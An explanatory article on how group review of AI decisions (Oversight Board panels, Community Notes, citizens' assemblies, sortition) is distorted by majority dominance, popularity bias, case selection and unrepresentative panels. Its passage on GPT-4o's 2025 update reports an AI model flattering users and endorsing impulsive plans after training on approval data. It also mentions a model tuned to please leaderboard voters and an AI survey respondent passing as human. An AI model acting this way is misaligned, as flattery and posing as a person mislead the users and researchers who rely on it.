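# Collective Review of AI Decisions: Majority Dominance, Popularity Bias, Unrepresentative Panels and How to Design Against Them

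## What collective review of AI decisions is and how it can mislead

In collective review, a group of people, rather than a single official or firm, judges the decisions or outputs of an automated system. The system may be a classifier that removes social media posts, a program that selects welfare applications for investigation, or a chatbot. The group may be five people who confer over one case or many thousands who never meet. They may restore a deleted post, put a correction under a false claim, advise a city against using a program, or influence how a model answers questions.

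Organisers often attribute the result to the whole group, with phrases such as "the panel found" or "the public wants". Sometimes that wording is accurate, but it can also hide that a majority, a few talkative members or an organised bloc produced the result, or that the people whom the system treats worst were absent. The result depends heavily on choices that seem administrative, such as whom to invite and which comments to show at the top of a page.

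### The main forms

A panel is a small group that meets to judge particular cases or a system. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, judges single cases. Five members decide each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve their decision. In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem, spread over eight text images, that criticised the government and called on readers to protest. According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, no user reported the post, but Meta's automated systems flagged the second image, which contained two slurs for gay men and trans women. A moderator who could see only that image ruled that it broke the rules on hateful conduct. Meta removed the post, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. After the Board took up the case, Meta's policy experts looked at all eight images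 and reversed the decision. The Board also found the removal wrong, because the poem used the slurs to attack indifference to policies that hurt vulnerable groups. A digital jury is a similar panel made up of ordinary users. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan et al., 2022) described one to survey participants as six randomly selected Facebook users who deliberate by video.

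A rating crowd is a large, open group whose members judge items separately, usually without discussion. On the social network X, volunteers in the Community Notes programme rate short notes that add context to posts. Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* reproduces a note correcting a user's claim that whales are not mammals, and describes the programme as the largest attempt at "bridging" a crowd. Bridging means favouring items supported across groups that usually disagree. AI programs now write some of the notes, so the volunteers sometimes review AI output.

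Citizens' juries assess a whole system or class of systems. Organisers typically choose members by lottery, brief them and let them question experts. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes a similar but larger process, the Community Forums that Meta runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Across two forums, 1,500 people from six countries deliberated in small groups about AI chatbots and agents.

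A single case cannot show how an AI system treats people in general, so a jury judging the system needs figures from many cases. Amsterdam built a tool called Smart Check to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, carried by the Pulitzer Center, the city followed emerging best practice but found in a pilot on live applications that the system was still not fair and effective. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the official Dutch list of government algorithms, gives September 2023 as the tool's end date. City officials ran the pilot without a citizens' jury, but a jury asked to judge such a tool would need the same kind of figures.

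Members of an annotator pool label or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model on their judgments. Their opinions shape the model's behaviour, but the pool issues no verdict for people to read. In a related project, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a "constitution" of public principles for AI, Tech Policy Press reports. This group differed from an annotator pool because its members wrote principles instead of labelling outputs.

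Well-documented public influence on AI training seems to be uncommon. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) compiled 131 projects that gave affected people or frontline workers a documented way to influence an AI system. Participation was concentrated in problem framing, evaluation and governance, and was less common in model development and training. The inventory focuses on public, civic and humanitarian projects, so it provides little evidence about commercial labelling work. Mushkani also repeats a long-standing criticism that people in participatory projects may supply data or lend credibility without having any real influence over decisions. This criticism applies fairly strongly to annotators.

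Collective review is narrower than public opposition to AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, deploy or govern AI, through complaints, lawsuits, protests and campaigns. British students, for example, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded A-level exams. Protesters choose their own target and question, whereas in a collective review the organiser, often the firm or agency under review, usually chooses both. The paper lists restricting contestation and making strategic concessions among institutions' responses, and an invitation to join a panel could serve either purpose.

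### Why use a group at all

Much of the demand for review comes from the idea of contestability, the ability to challenge or appeal an algorithmic decision. Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions, obtain human intervention and express their point of view. In 2019, Australia's government proposed contestability as a principle for AI, asking for "an efficient process" by which a person can challenge the use or output of an algorithm. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions on the proposal. Respondents broadly agreed that contestability exists to protect individuals and calls for the same processes as a challenge to a human decision, but they disagreed on what it fundamentally is.

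These texts do not require review by a group. Lyons and colleagues report that guidance on the European rule suggests an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, which one employee could carry out. The case for a group therefore depends on other reasons, such as local knowledge. A single reviewer may not know the language, politics or in-jokes that give a post its meaning, and a group with the right members can supply that knowledge.

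Legitimacy is another reason for collective review. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines it as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully, and argues that accuracy alone does not produce that belief. People also want reasons they can follow and a credible second look, which a lone employee of the firm that made the decision is poorly placed to offer. But in Abiri's account, a court-like body such as the Oversight Board can legitimate only how a platform moderates speech, not the fact that a private company holds that power.

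Groups can also average out individual error. If five reviewers each judge a case correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. But a group can do worse than a single reviewer when its members share a blind spot. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because none of them understands the dialect of the post, the majority will be right about 32% of the time. Reviewers' mistakes may also not be independent. In the Argentine case, the Oversight Board noted that reviewers saw only the flagged image and worked under guidance that restricted their use of context. A second opinion under those conditions added little to the first, and adding more reviewers would not have fixed the problem.

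### An invented example

A hypothetical case illustrates these difficulties. A platform uses a classifier to remove posts that it scores as abusive. Group A makes up 80% of the platform's users and group B makes up 20%. Members of group B write in a dialect that the classifier often misclassifies, so it removes many of their harmless posts. The platform picks one removed post and asks all users to answer yes or no to whether the removal was wrong.

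| Group | Share of users | Say the removal was wrong | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 35% | 28 points |
| B | 20% | 80% | 16 points |
| All users | 100% | 44% | 44 points |

A simple majority vote therefore upholds the removal, 56% to 44%, although four in five members of the group that knows the dialect think it was a mistake.

The figures are made up, but this kind of error does happen. In September 2025 a Brazilian user posted a series of images in honour of lesbian relationships among older women. Two of the images contained a slur that, the user explained, lesbians like her use to reclaim it. Meta removed a different image, which did not contain the word. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* overturned the removal and repeated an earlier warning that over-moderation of persecuted minorities' speech is serious and widespread. Meta's *Post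 Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) dates the decision to April 28, 2026. The Board picks its cases for their significance, so they show that such errors recur, but not how often.

### Three distortions

Consensus capture has no settled definition in research on group decisions. Here it means that an organiser reports an outcome as the group's agreement when only part of the group set it, whether that part was the majority, the most talkative members or an organised bloc. For example, if a panel splits six to four, the organiser can avoid misleading anyone by reporting the split instead of announcing that "the panel agreed", which hides the four members' disagreement.

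A pseudoconsensus is a false consensus that forms when members go along because they feel that others expect them to. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), a study of simulated policy debates among language models, uses "debate capture" for agents that abandon their assigned minority viewpoint after encountering the majority's arguments. The term fits people less well, because they may change their minds for good reasons. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) separates definitions of consensus that can be tested by counting votes from others, such as "unity, not unanimity", that voting may undermine.

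A unanimous show of hands does not reveal how the group reached agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) summarises older experimental research on how this happens. People follow others partly because others may know something and partly to fit in, and groups dwell on information everyone already has and neglect what only one member knows. In the invented example, the one member who knows what a dialect phrase means may never get to explain it.

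Popularity bias is the tendency of items that already have attention or votes to gain more, whatever their merit, while others go unseen. If the platform lists disputed removals by number of votes, a well-known user's deleted post might collect 500 votes on its first day and stay at the top, while a post from group B sits on the ninth page with two votes. The second post has so few because hardly anyone has opened it, not because readers found the complaint weak. Even if every vote is sincere, the list will mislead anyone who reads it as a ranking of the worst mistakes.

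Representation bias is a systematic difference between the people who review and the people they are supposed to represent. The Australian consultation on contestability, which covered how people should be able to challenge algorithms, is an example. Lyons and colleagues point out that most of the submissions they analysed came from academia and the private sector, and that many voices were missing, particularly those of the vulnerable communities most severely affected by algorithmic decisions. People in these communities are also the most likely to need to challenge such decisions.

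These faults can occur separately. Suppose a panel has eight members from group A and two from group B, in exact proportion to the platform's users. In a show of hands, the eight vote first to uphold the removal, and the two, who privately think it was wrong, do the same. The organiser announces a unanimous verdict. This panel was representative, but the majority dominated it. Suppose instead that all ten members come from group A, vote by secret ballot without discussion, and see the exact count published. Nobody has dominated this panel, but it is unrepresentative and may contain no one who can read the post. A secret ballot would have helped only the first panel, and a quota for group B only the second. Popularity bias could distort the work of either panel before it met, if its agenda contained only cases that had already attracted wide attention.

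### When "the majority decided" is a good answer

The case for majority rule is strong when everyone must live under one rule, the stakes are similar for all, and the losers of one vote have a fair chance of winning the next. A platform choosing between deleting abusive posts and hiding them behind a warning needs some way to decide. If it required near-unanimity, a few holdouts could block a decision, and reluctant members would be under pressure to feign agreement, which is how pseudoconsensus arises.

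The claim weakens when the same people lose every time or when most voters lack knowledge that the question requires. Both conditions hold for group B. Even when a majority is entitled to win, the losers' reasons are worth keeping. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treats dissent as informative, warns that premature consensus can silence disagreement and weaken legitimacy, and aims for "losers' consent", the willingness of people on the losing side to accept the outcome. The thesis *Beyond Majority* adds that averages and majority counts may ignore why people disagree. Among the 65% of group A who defend the removal, some may mistake a friendly phrase for an insult, while others may understand the phrase but want a stricter platform. The 56% who uphold the removal include both kinds of voter, counted the same way.

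The difference matters because only the first group has made a mistake. The question of what a phrase means to the people who use it has a correct answer, or something near one, and speakers of the dialect are better placed to give it. Adding votes from people who don't understand the post does not improve the evidence. How much rough language a platform should tolerate, and how many wrongful removals it should accept in order to catch real abuse, are questions of value that no expert can settle by looking up the answer.

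*Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a dispute over values with COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Decision makers may care most about its overall accuracy, while defendants may care more about its false positive rate, the share of people who would not reoffend that the algorithm marks as likely to reoffend. It is a position paper and reports no experiment. It recommends that a review expose such conflicts of interest before anyone looks for the "right" measure or counts a majority, and it accepts that deliberation may end without consensus.

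The remaining question is how much say each person should have. The argument for equal say is that every user lives with the platform's rules, and members of group A also suffer when abusive posts stay up. There are two separate arguments for giving extra say to the affected group, the people on whom the decisions under review fall most heavily. First, members of group B know more about the dialect, which is a reason to trust them on what posts mean but not to let them set the platform's tolerance for insults. Second, they bear most of the wrongful removals, which is a reason to give their interests more weight on the question of value, whether or not they know more.

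Extra say can mean reserved seats, heavier votes or a right to block a decision. Developers face the same choice in jury learning, a method that lets them specify whose labels a classifier should follow. Whatever the form, someone has to decide who counts as affected and by how much. In the invented example, enough extra weight for group B would turn the 44% into a majority, so an organiser who sets that weight after seeing the votes can choose the outcome.

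## Choosing the decisions to review and the question to ask

An organiser can also determine much of a review's outcome before anyone votes, by choosing which decisions the reviewers see and what to ask about them. In the invented example, the platform picked a harmless post in group B's dialect. If it had picked a clear threat of violence, both groups would probably have upheld the removal, and the classifier would have seemed reliable.

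Organisers will find different errors depending on whether they wait for complaints and appeals, review the items that have drawn the most attention, or randomly sample all of the system's decisions.

| Source of cases | Errors it tends to find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | Errors that hurt someone who noticed, objected and knew how to appeal | Errors that people never noticed or saw no point in contesting |
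| Attention (most viewed or most flagged) | Errors with a wide reach or a well-connected victim | Errors affecting people with small audiences, and posts that a filter removed before anyone saw them |
| Random sample, stratified by affected group | Common errors, reported or not, with an estimate of their rate in each group | Rare but severe errors, and patterns that emerge only when people compare cases |

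### Who appeals

An appeal can supply information that the automated record lacks, such as the Brazilian user's explanation of the slur in her post. But a person must first notice the decision, object to it and find out how to contest it. If those steps are harder for one group, many of that group's cases never reach reviewers.

Suppose the platform in the invented example has 800,000 users in group A and 200,000 in group B. In one month its classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each group, all by different users. One in five affected users in group A appeals, compared with one in fifty in group B, where fewer people know how to appeal or expect it to work.

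| Group | Wrongful removals | Share who appeal | Appeals | Wrongful removals per 1,000 users | Appeals per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 5 | 0.10 |

Group B had half of the wrongful removals but filed only 9% of these appeals. Its members were four times as likely as members of group A to lose a harmless post, yet anyone reading only the appeals would conclude that they were less affected. A panel drawing ten of these 220 cases at random would have nearly a 40% chance of seeing none from group B.

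Appeal rates for wrongful decisions are hard to measure, because someone must first establish which decisions were wrong. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of the 230 had difficulties, such as missing instructions or no reply. The survey can't be used to estimate a general appeal rate, because people who answer questions about moderation probably care about it more than most users do.

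The design of a form can also discourage people from reporting content or appealing decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, European users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content on the two platforms. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing against moderation decisions could not explain why or provide evidence. Under commitments that the Commission has since made binding, Meta must make the reporting tool accessible within two clicks and give people who appeal a text box and space for three files. Without such a box, an explanation like the Brazilian user's might never reach a reviewer.

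### Which appeals reach a reviewer

Most appeals never reach a panel. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 cases submitted in 2024 and 65 decisions issued, or roughly one decision for every 8,600 submissions. The ratio is approximate because some decisions may concern appeals from the year before. With so few cases decided, the choice of cases probably shapes the Board's output at least as much as its members' votes do.

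The submissions were also spread unevenly across regions. Users in the United States and Canada filed 33% of them and users in Europe 25%. Central and South Asia, which includes India, the country with the most Facebook users, accounted for 7%, and Sub-Saharan Africa for 3%. A low share could mean that people in a region appeal too rarely, that Meta makes fewer mistakes there, or that it has fewer users there. An organiser would need a separate estimate of errors by region to tell these explanations apart.

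Data from the European Union show how organised groups and platforms can shape a set of cases. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, gives non-binding rulings on disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. Its staff could examine the content in nearly 3,000 cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

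That figure is not the platforms' error rate, because people chose which decisions to dispute and presumably picked the ones that looked wrong to them. Civil society organisations also filed in bulk. Three of them, which campaign against hate speech in Slovakia, Poland and the Balkan diaspora, account for more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed cases about content that a platform had left up. The Centre sided against the platform in 68% of the three organisations' cases, so they were finding real breaches by its standards. Many of the victims might never have filed a dispute themselves. Still, the full set of cases partly reflects where these three organisations looked, so it is not a reliable picture of hate speech in Europe.

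The platforms had more influence when they withheld material. In 72% of the Centre's decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default without judging the case. The problem was worst for account suspensions, where more than 5,000 disputes were eligible but the Centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. Counting the default rulings together with the reviewed ones would give the result that the Centre overturned 88% of platform decisions, although reviewers had examined only about a quarter of the cases. An organiser should therefore publish how many cases dropped out at each stage and who caused the loss.

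A raw count of appeals can also mislead in the other direction. *Appeals by Reporters*, a disclosure by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 153 appeals from people who had reported content. Automattic classed 144 as invalid because they did not contest a decision on an earlier report, and it approved one of the remaining nine. Dividing that one approval by all 153 appeals would show very little about the quality of the original decisions.

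### Cases that attract attention

Choosing decisions by how much attention a post gets is sensible when harm grows with reach. A wrong fact-check on a post with a million views misleads more people than the same mistake on a post with ten. But views and flags also depend on how famous and how organised the people involved are, and posts that a filter removes early get few views. No user had reported the Argentine poem that Meta's systems removed, so a list of the most flagged posts would not have included it.

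Publicity can also affect which decisions are reviewed. More than 500 people complained to the BBC about Facebook and Instagram bans that they could not appeal or discuss with anyone at Meta. According to MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*, the company frequently reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases. Those reversals suggest that many of the bans were mistakes, but users whose cases were not raised by a journalist did not have this help.

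A prominent case may also not represent ordinary ones, particularly when the firm under review chooses it. Meta referred the Oversight Board's pilot case on account bans, which concerned an Instagram account with 70,000 followers that had posted threats against a journalist. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* reports that the Board upheld the ban. The Board also received more than 750 public comments, many from people who complained that Meta had closed their accounts without explaining why or letting them appeal, and it used the case to criticise the process. If it had ruled only on the referred account, the public record would have contained one justified ban and nothing about the other closures.

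Research can have the same bias. Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented, high-impact cases and found their 43 disputes over AI through earlier studies, news coverage and a public database of AI incidents. They do not present the set as exhaustive. They observe that individuals usually start a challenge after a tangible loss, while public-interest groups take up harms that are diffuse or hard to trace to one victim. Where no such group exists, those harms may never be appealed or reported in the news.

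### Users who investigate together

Some errors become visible only when people compare their experiences. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which ordinary users detected and tested harmful behaviour in systems they used. In one case, a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's cropping algorithm showed only Madland. Other users then posted test images and offered evidence for and against a racial pattern. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it.

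A single cropped photograph would have made a weak appeal, because any one crop could be an accident. The users built a case by varying the pictures and repeating the test. Small business owners similarly investigated whether Yelp's review filter disadvantaged firms that did not advertise with the site. Shen and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which someone notices a problem, others hear of it, users form and test hypotheses, and in some cases the company fixes the system.

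The paper also explains that professional testers can miss such problems because they lack the cultural background to recognise a harm or fail to foresee how people will use the system. One product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning program, and learned only after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". The evidence comes from a handful of cases, most of which became known because they attracted attention, so it cannot show how often user investigations succeed. Organisers can apply this by letting people submit a suspected pattern with several examples, instead of accepting only appeals about single decisions.

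### Random samples

A stratified random sample divides decisions into groups and draws cases at random from each. Unlike appeals or flags, it can show how often the system errs. Suppose the classifier in the invented example removed 10,000 posts by group A and 4,000 by group B in the month, including the 1,000 wrongful removals in each group. The organiser draws 200 removals from each group and gives them to reviewers who understand the posts. They should find about 20 mistakes in group A's sample and 50 in group B's, which gives error rates of 10% and 25%. Multiplying each rate by the group's total removals gives the 1,000 wrongful removals in each group.

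The estimate for group B would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true number of wrongful removals could plausibly lie between about 760 and 1,240. That range is wide, but it is far closer to the truth than the 20 cases in the appeals file. The organiser must keep the groups separate or weight them by size. Pooling the 400 cases without weighting would give an overall error rate of 17.5%, when the true figure is 14.3%, because the sample deliberately over-represents group B.

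Sampling can still miss faults. A fault that affects one removal in 5,000 has only about an 8% chance of appearing among 400 cases, however serious it is. A sample of removals contains no abusive posts that the classifier wrongly left up, so those need a separate sample. The platform may also not know who belongs to group B. If it identifies the group with software that misreads the same dialect, it will sort some of the most relevant posts into the wrong group.

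For most reviews, it makes sense to combine a random sample of decisions with places reserved for appeals, high-reach cases and patterns that users have reported. The organiser should record how each case was selected and calculate error rates from the random sample alone.

### What the question asks

The wording of the question matters even when the cases are well chosen. Reviewers can say whether they like a post, whether a factual description of it is correct, or whether it breaks a rule. Someone may find a joke tasteless, agree it contains a swear word and still think the rule permits it.

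In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared the last two kinds of question. They wrote rules for four settings: an office or school dress code, a school meal policy, a list of dogs allowed in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each setting, they took 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 online workers answer each kind of question about each one.

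Workers in the factual condition did not see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. Workers in the normative condition read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

The factual wording produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference between the two groups of workers was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. It was significant for about 63% of the meals on which workers in the factual condition had disagreed with one another.

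A gap of that size can reverse a majority. If 58% of reviewers call an item a violation under one wording and 42% under the other, the verdict depends on which wording the organiser chose.

Telling workers in the factual condition about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. The order in which workers in the normative condition judged the violation and the features did not matter either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, whereas a mistaken description seems less serious.

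The wording also affected AI models trained on the answers. Models trained on the factual labels were more likely to report violations in cases where people who were asked about the rule saw none. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. A platform that asks annotators "Is there an insult here?" and deletes every post that gets a yes may therefore moderate more harshly than the same annotators would if asked whether each post broke the rule.

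The rules were invented, and all the workers came from one online marketplace. The comment setting, which most resembles content moderation, showed one of the smaller effects. The experiments also do not prove that the normative answer is always better, since reviewers who dislike a rule might stretch the facts to avoid applying it. A panel judging whether the classifier applied a rule properly should read the rule, answer that question, and record which facts it relied on. In the invented example, those records would show whether members of group A had mistaken a friendly phrase for an insult.

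A fixed list of answers can also leave out what people want to say. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines a San Francisco system that assigned children to schools from families' ranked lists. Families could rank any of 72 elementary schools, but a parent without a car might be unable to get a child to a distant one. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they could not request by ranking existing schools. Similarly, panel members who can only choose "restore" or "remove" for a post cannot say that the platform should stop using the classifier on that dialect. An open question at the end would let them say so.

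### When approval stands in for quality

"Do you like this?" is the easiest question to ask, and AI developers can collect millions of answers to it. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

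In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A user praised for a bad business plan, for example, may click thumbs-up long before the plan fails.

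More approval data did not expose the problem. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because the results were favourable. It then promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the results looked good. In its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score little more than a third of GPT-4o's. The company made this measurement itself, but it at least measures sycophancy, which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not.

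Voting leaderboards turn approval into a public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt of their choice, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The operators convert the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Visitors don't have to check whether an answer is true before they vote.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argued that the contest also favoured large companies. Some could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received about 30% between them. Such data can help a developer tune a model to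 the voters' tastes.

Testing many versions and picking the one with the highest score inflates that score, even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each receive a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above their true level. Fresh votes after release would gradually correct this error, but the developer would keep any real advantage from finding the version that voters like most.

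LMArena, the organisation running the site, disputed the paper's figures and its charge of unfairness. It replied that every developer was free to submit more models, and that listing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public could not try them. But it indicated that it would change how it selected models for contests. Earlier that month it had tightened its policies after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to please human voters. That version reached second place, while the public release later ranked 32nd.

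## Choosing the reviewers

Anyone who visits Chatbot Arena can vote, so its rankings reflect the tastes of people who seek it out. Other organisers pay members of survey panels, draw names by lottery or recruit extra people from the affected group. These methods differ in price, and each misses different people.

### Open volunteering

With open volunteering, the organiser announces the review and accepts everyone who signs up, perhaps after a simple check such as a minimum account age. X recruits Community Notes contributors roughly this way. The method costs little per reviewer and can supply enough people to judge thousands of items. Its defenders also say that volunteers care about the subject, and that an open call can attract people with knowledge the organiser did not know it needed, like the Twitter users who tested the cropping algorithm.

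Open calls miss people who lack time or confidence, or who never hear about the review. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that even when organisers invite people at random, which an open call does not do, those who accept are likely to be older and more educated than the population.

It is also easy to pack. Suppose 1,000 users of the platform in the invented example vote on the deleted post and 440 say the removal was wrong, the same share as in the whole population. If a campaign group then brings in 150 supporters who all vote to restore the post, that share rises to 51% and the verdict changes. A burst of new accounts shortly before a vote is a warning sign, although a news story could also cause one.

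### Quota samples from paid panels

Survey companies keep lists of people who answer questions for money. An organiser tells a company how many people it wants of each sex, age band and region, and the company invites people from its list until it fills each quota. This can take only a few days. At an assumed price of $5 per short questionnaire, 1,000 completed questionnaires would cost $5,000. Defenders of this method point out that payment attracts people who would never volunteer for a civic cause, and that quotas prevent the most obvious imbalances.

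Opt-in online panels miss people who are offline, who do not read the survey's language or who have never signed up. Some members also give false answers to collect the payment. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young adults and Hispanic adults* (Pew Research Center, 2024) describes a test in which 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Quotas cannot catch such people, because they can also lie about their age.

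Some respondents may be AI systems rather than people. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks he gave it. A company that pays a panel to judge its chatbot could therefore mistake AI-generated answers for human opinions.

### What demographic quotas leave out

A group can match the population on age and sex and still differ from it in opinions or political interest. In Luxembourg's 60-member climate assembly of 2022, 53% of members held only Luxembourgish nationality, the same share as in the population. But 43% of members found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the public, and 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60%.

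This happens because a quota fixes how many women or young people take part, but not which ones. In the invented example, suppose users who support the removal are one and a half times as likely to accept an invitation as users who oppose it, regardless of age or sex. Only 34% of the resulting panel would think the removal was wrong, instead of 44%, and splitting the age bands more finely would not help.

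Quotas on separate traits can also miss combinations of those traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of young women, who may be left out even when a panel meets its quotas for women and for young people. A ten-person panel with five women and five people under 40 could consist of five young men and five older women.

Organisers can also set quotas for opinions, but they rarely do. To set them, they need a reliable estimate of how many people in the population hold each opinion. For a new question, such as whether one post should have stayed up, no such estimate exists until someone runs a survey. Organisers also have to rely on volunteers to report their own opinions truthfully.

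### Sortition, step by step

Sortition means choosing panel members by lottery. Ideally, everyone has the same chance of a seat and everyone chosen attends, but in practice people can refuse. Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019 to discuss how the country could reach net zero emissions, is a well-documented example. Ariel Procaccia, who helped design the selection algorithm that many assemblies now use, describes the assembly in the Scientific American article *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*.

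Organisers first send invitations. The British organisers wrote to 30,000 households. In Germany, municipalities hold residents' contact details, so organisers can draw people from only a limited number of places. Gölz, Maly and colleagues address this problem in *City Sampling for Citizens’ Assemblies*. A platform could invite a random sample of accounts, but people with several accounts would be more likely to be invited.

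The people who accept the invitation form the pool. In Britain 1,727 people volunteered, about one for every 17 letters sent. Of the volunteers, 63% had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of the population, and people worried about climate change were also over-represented.

The organisers then set quotas. Climate Assembly UK had 110 seats and used seven criteria: gender, age, region, education, ethnicity, urban or rural residence, and views on climate change. About 80% of the population is urban, so 88 seats went to urban residents and 22 to rural ones.

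In the last step, a computer draws a panel that meets all the quotas. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that panellists often drop out on or around the first day, which can leave the panel too small or unbalanced. It proposes choosing a panel that can lose some members without becoming either.

Sortition is expensive. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of about £520,000, or roughly £4,700 per member, although this also paid for several weekends of discussion. Defenders of sortition value it because everyone has an equal chance of serving and a randomly chosen panel is hard to pack. They also point to Ireland, where 99 randomly selected citizens recommended legalising abortion and 66% of voters then voted to repeal the constitutional ban. But a lottery cannot include people who ignore the invitation, and quotas correct only for imbalances in the traits that the organiser measures.

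### How the final draw works

Older selection programs filled the seats one at a time. Each time, they chose a trait that was short of its quota, such as being aged 30 to 44, and picked someone at random from the volunteers who had it. If the quotas could no longer be met, they started again. This usually produced a valid panel, but it left some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. When researchers simulated the process on the Climate Assembly UK pool, the volunteers least likely to be picked had a chance below 0.03%.

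In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) introduced a replacement called LEXIMIN, which gives each possible panel a probability and draws a whole panel by lottery instead of filling seats one by one. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them. LEXIMIN makes the lowest of these chances as high as the quotas allow. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as possible without lowering the first, then the third, and so on.

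Suppose a panel has one seat for group A and one for group B, and three people from A and one from B volunteer. The volunteer from B is certain to serve, so there are three possible panels, one for each volunteer from A. A lottery that gave these panels probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% would meet the quotas but nearly exclude two people. LEXIMIN gives each panel a probability of one third, because any other split would give someone a lower chance.

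Real pools contain too many possible panels to list, so the program starts with a few. It finds the fairest lottery over them, then adds whichever new panel would improve the result most. It repeats these two steps until no new panel would help.

On the British pool, LEXIMIN could guarantee every volunteer at least a 2.6% chance of selection. This is well below the average of 6.4%, but the quotas allowed little more. They gave the most educated volunteers, who numbered about 1,090, only about 30 seats, so that group's average chance could not be much above 2.7%. Across ten real pools, Flanigan and colleagues found that the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of the chance under a perfectly equal lottery.

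This fairness applies only among volunteers. In the invented example, if the classifier's harsh treatment has made members of group B unwilling to deal with the platform at all, no selection algorithm can include them.

### Volunteers who misreport their traits

Quotas reward people who claim to belong to a group that is scarce among the volunteers. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person climate panel with eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly is competing with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of getting one. By claiming to be less concerned, the same person joins a group of five competing for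 two seats and has a 40% chance. If that person is selected, the less concerned group loses one of its two reserved seats.

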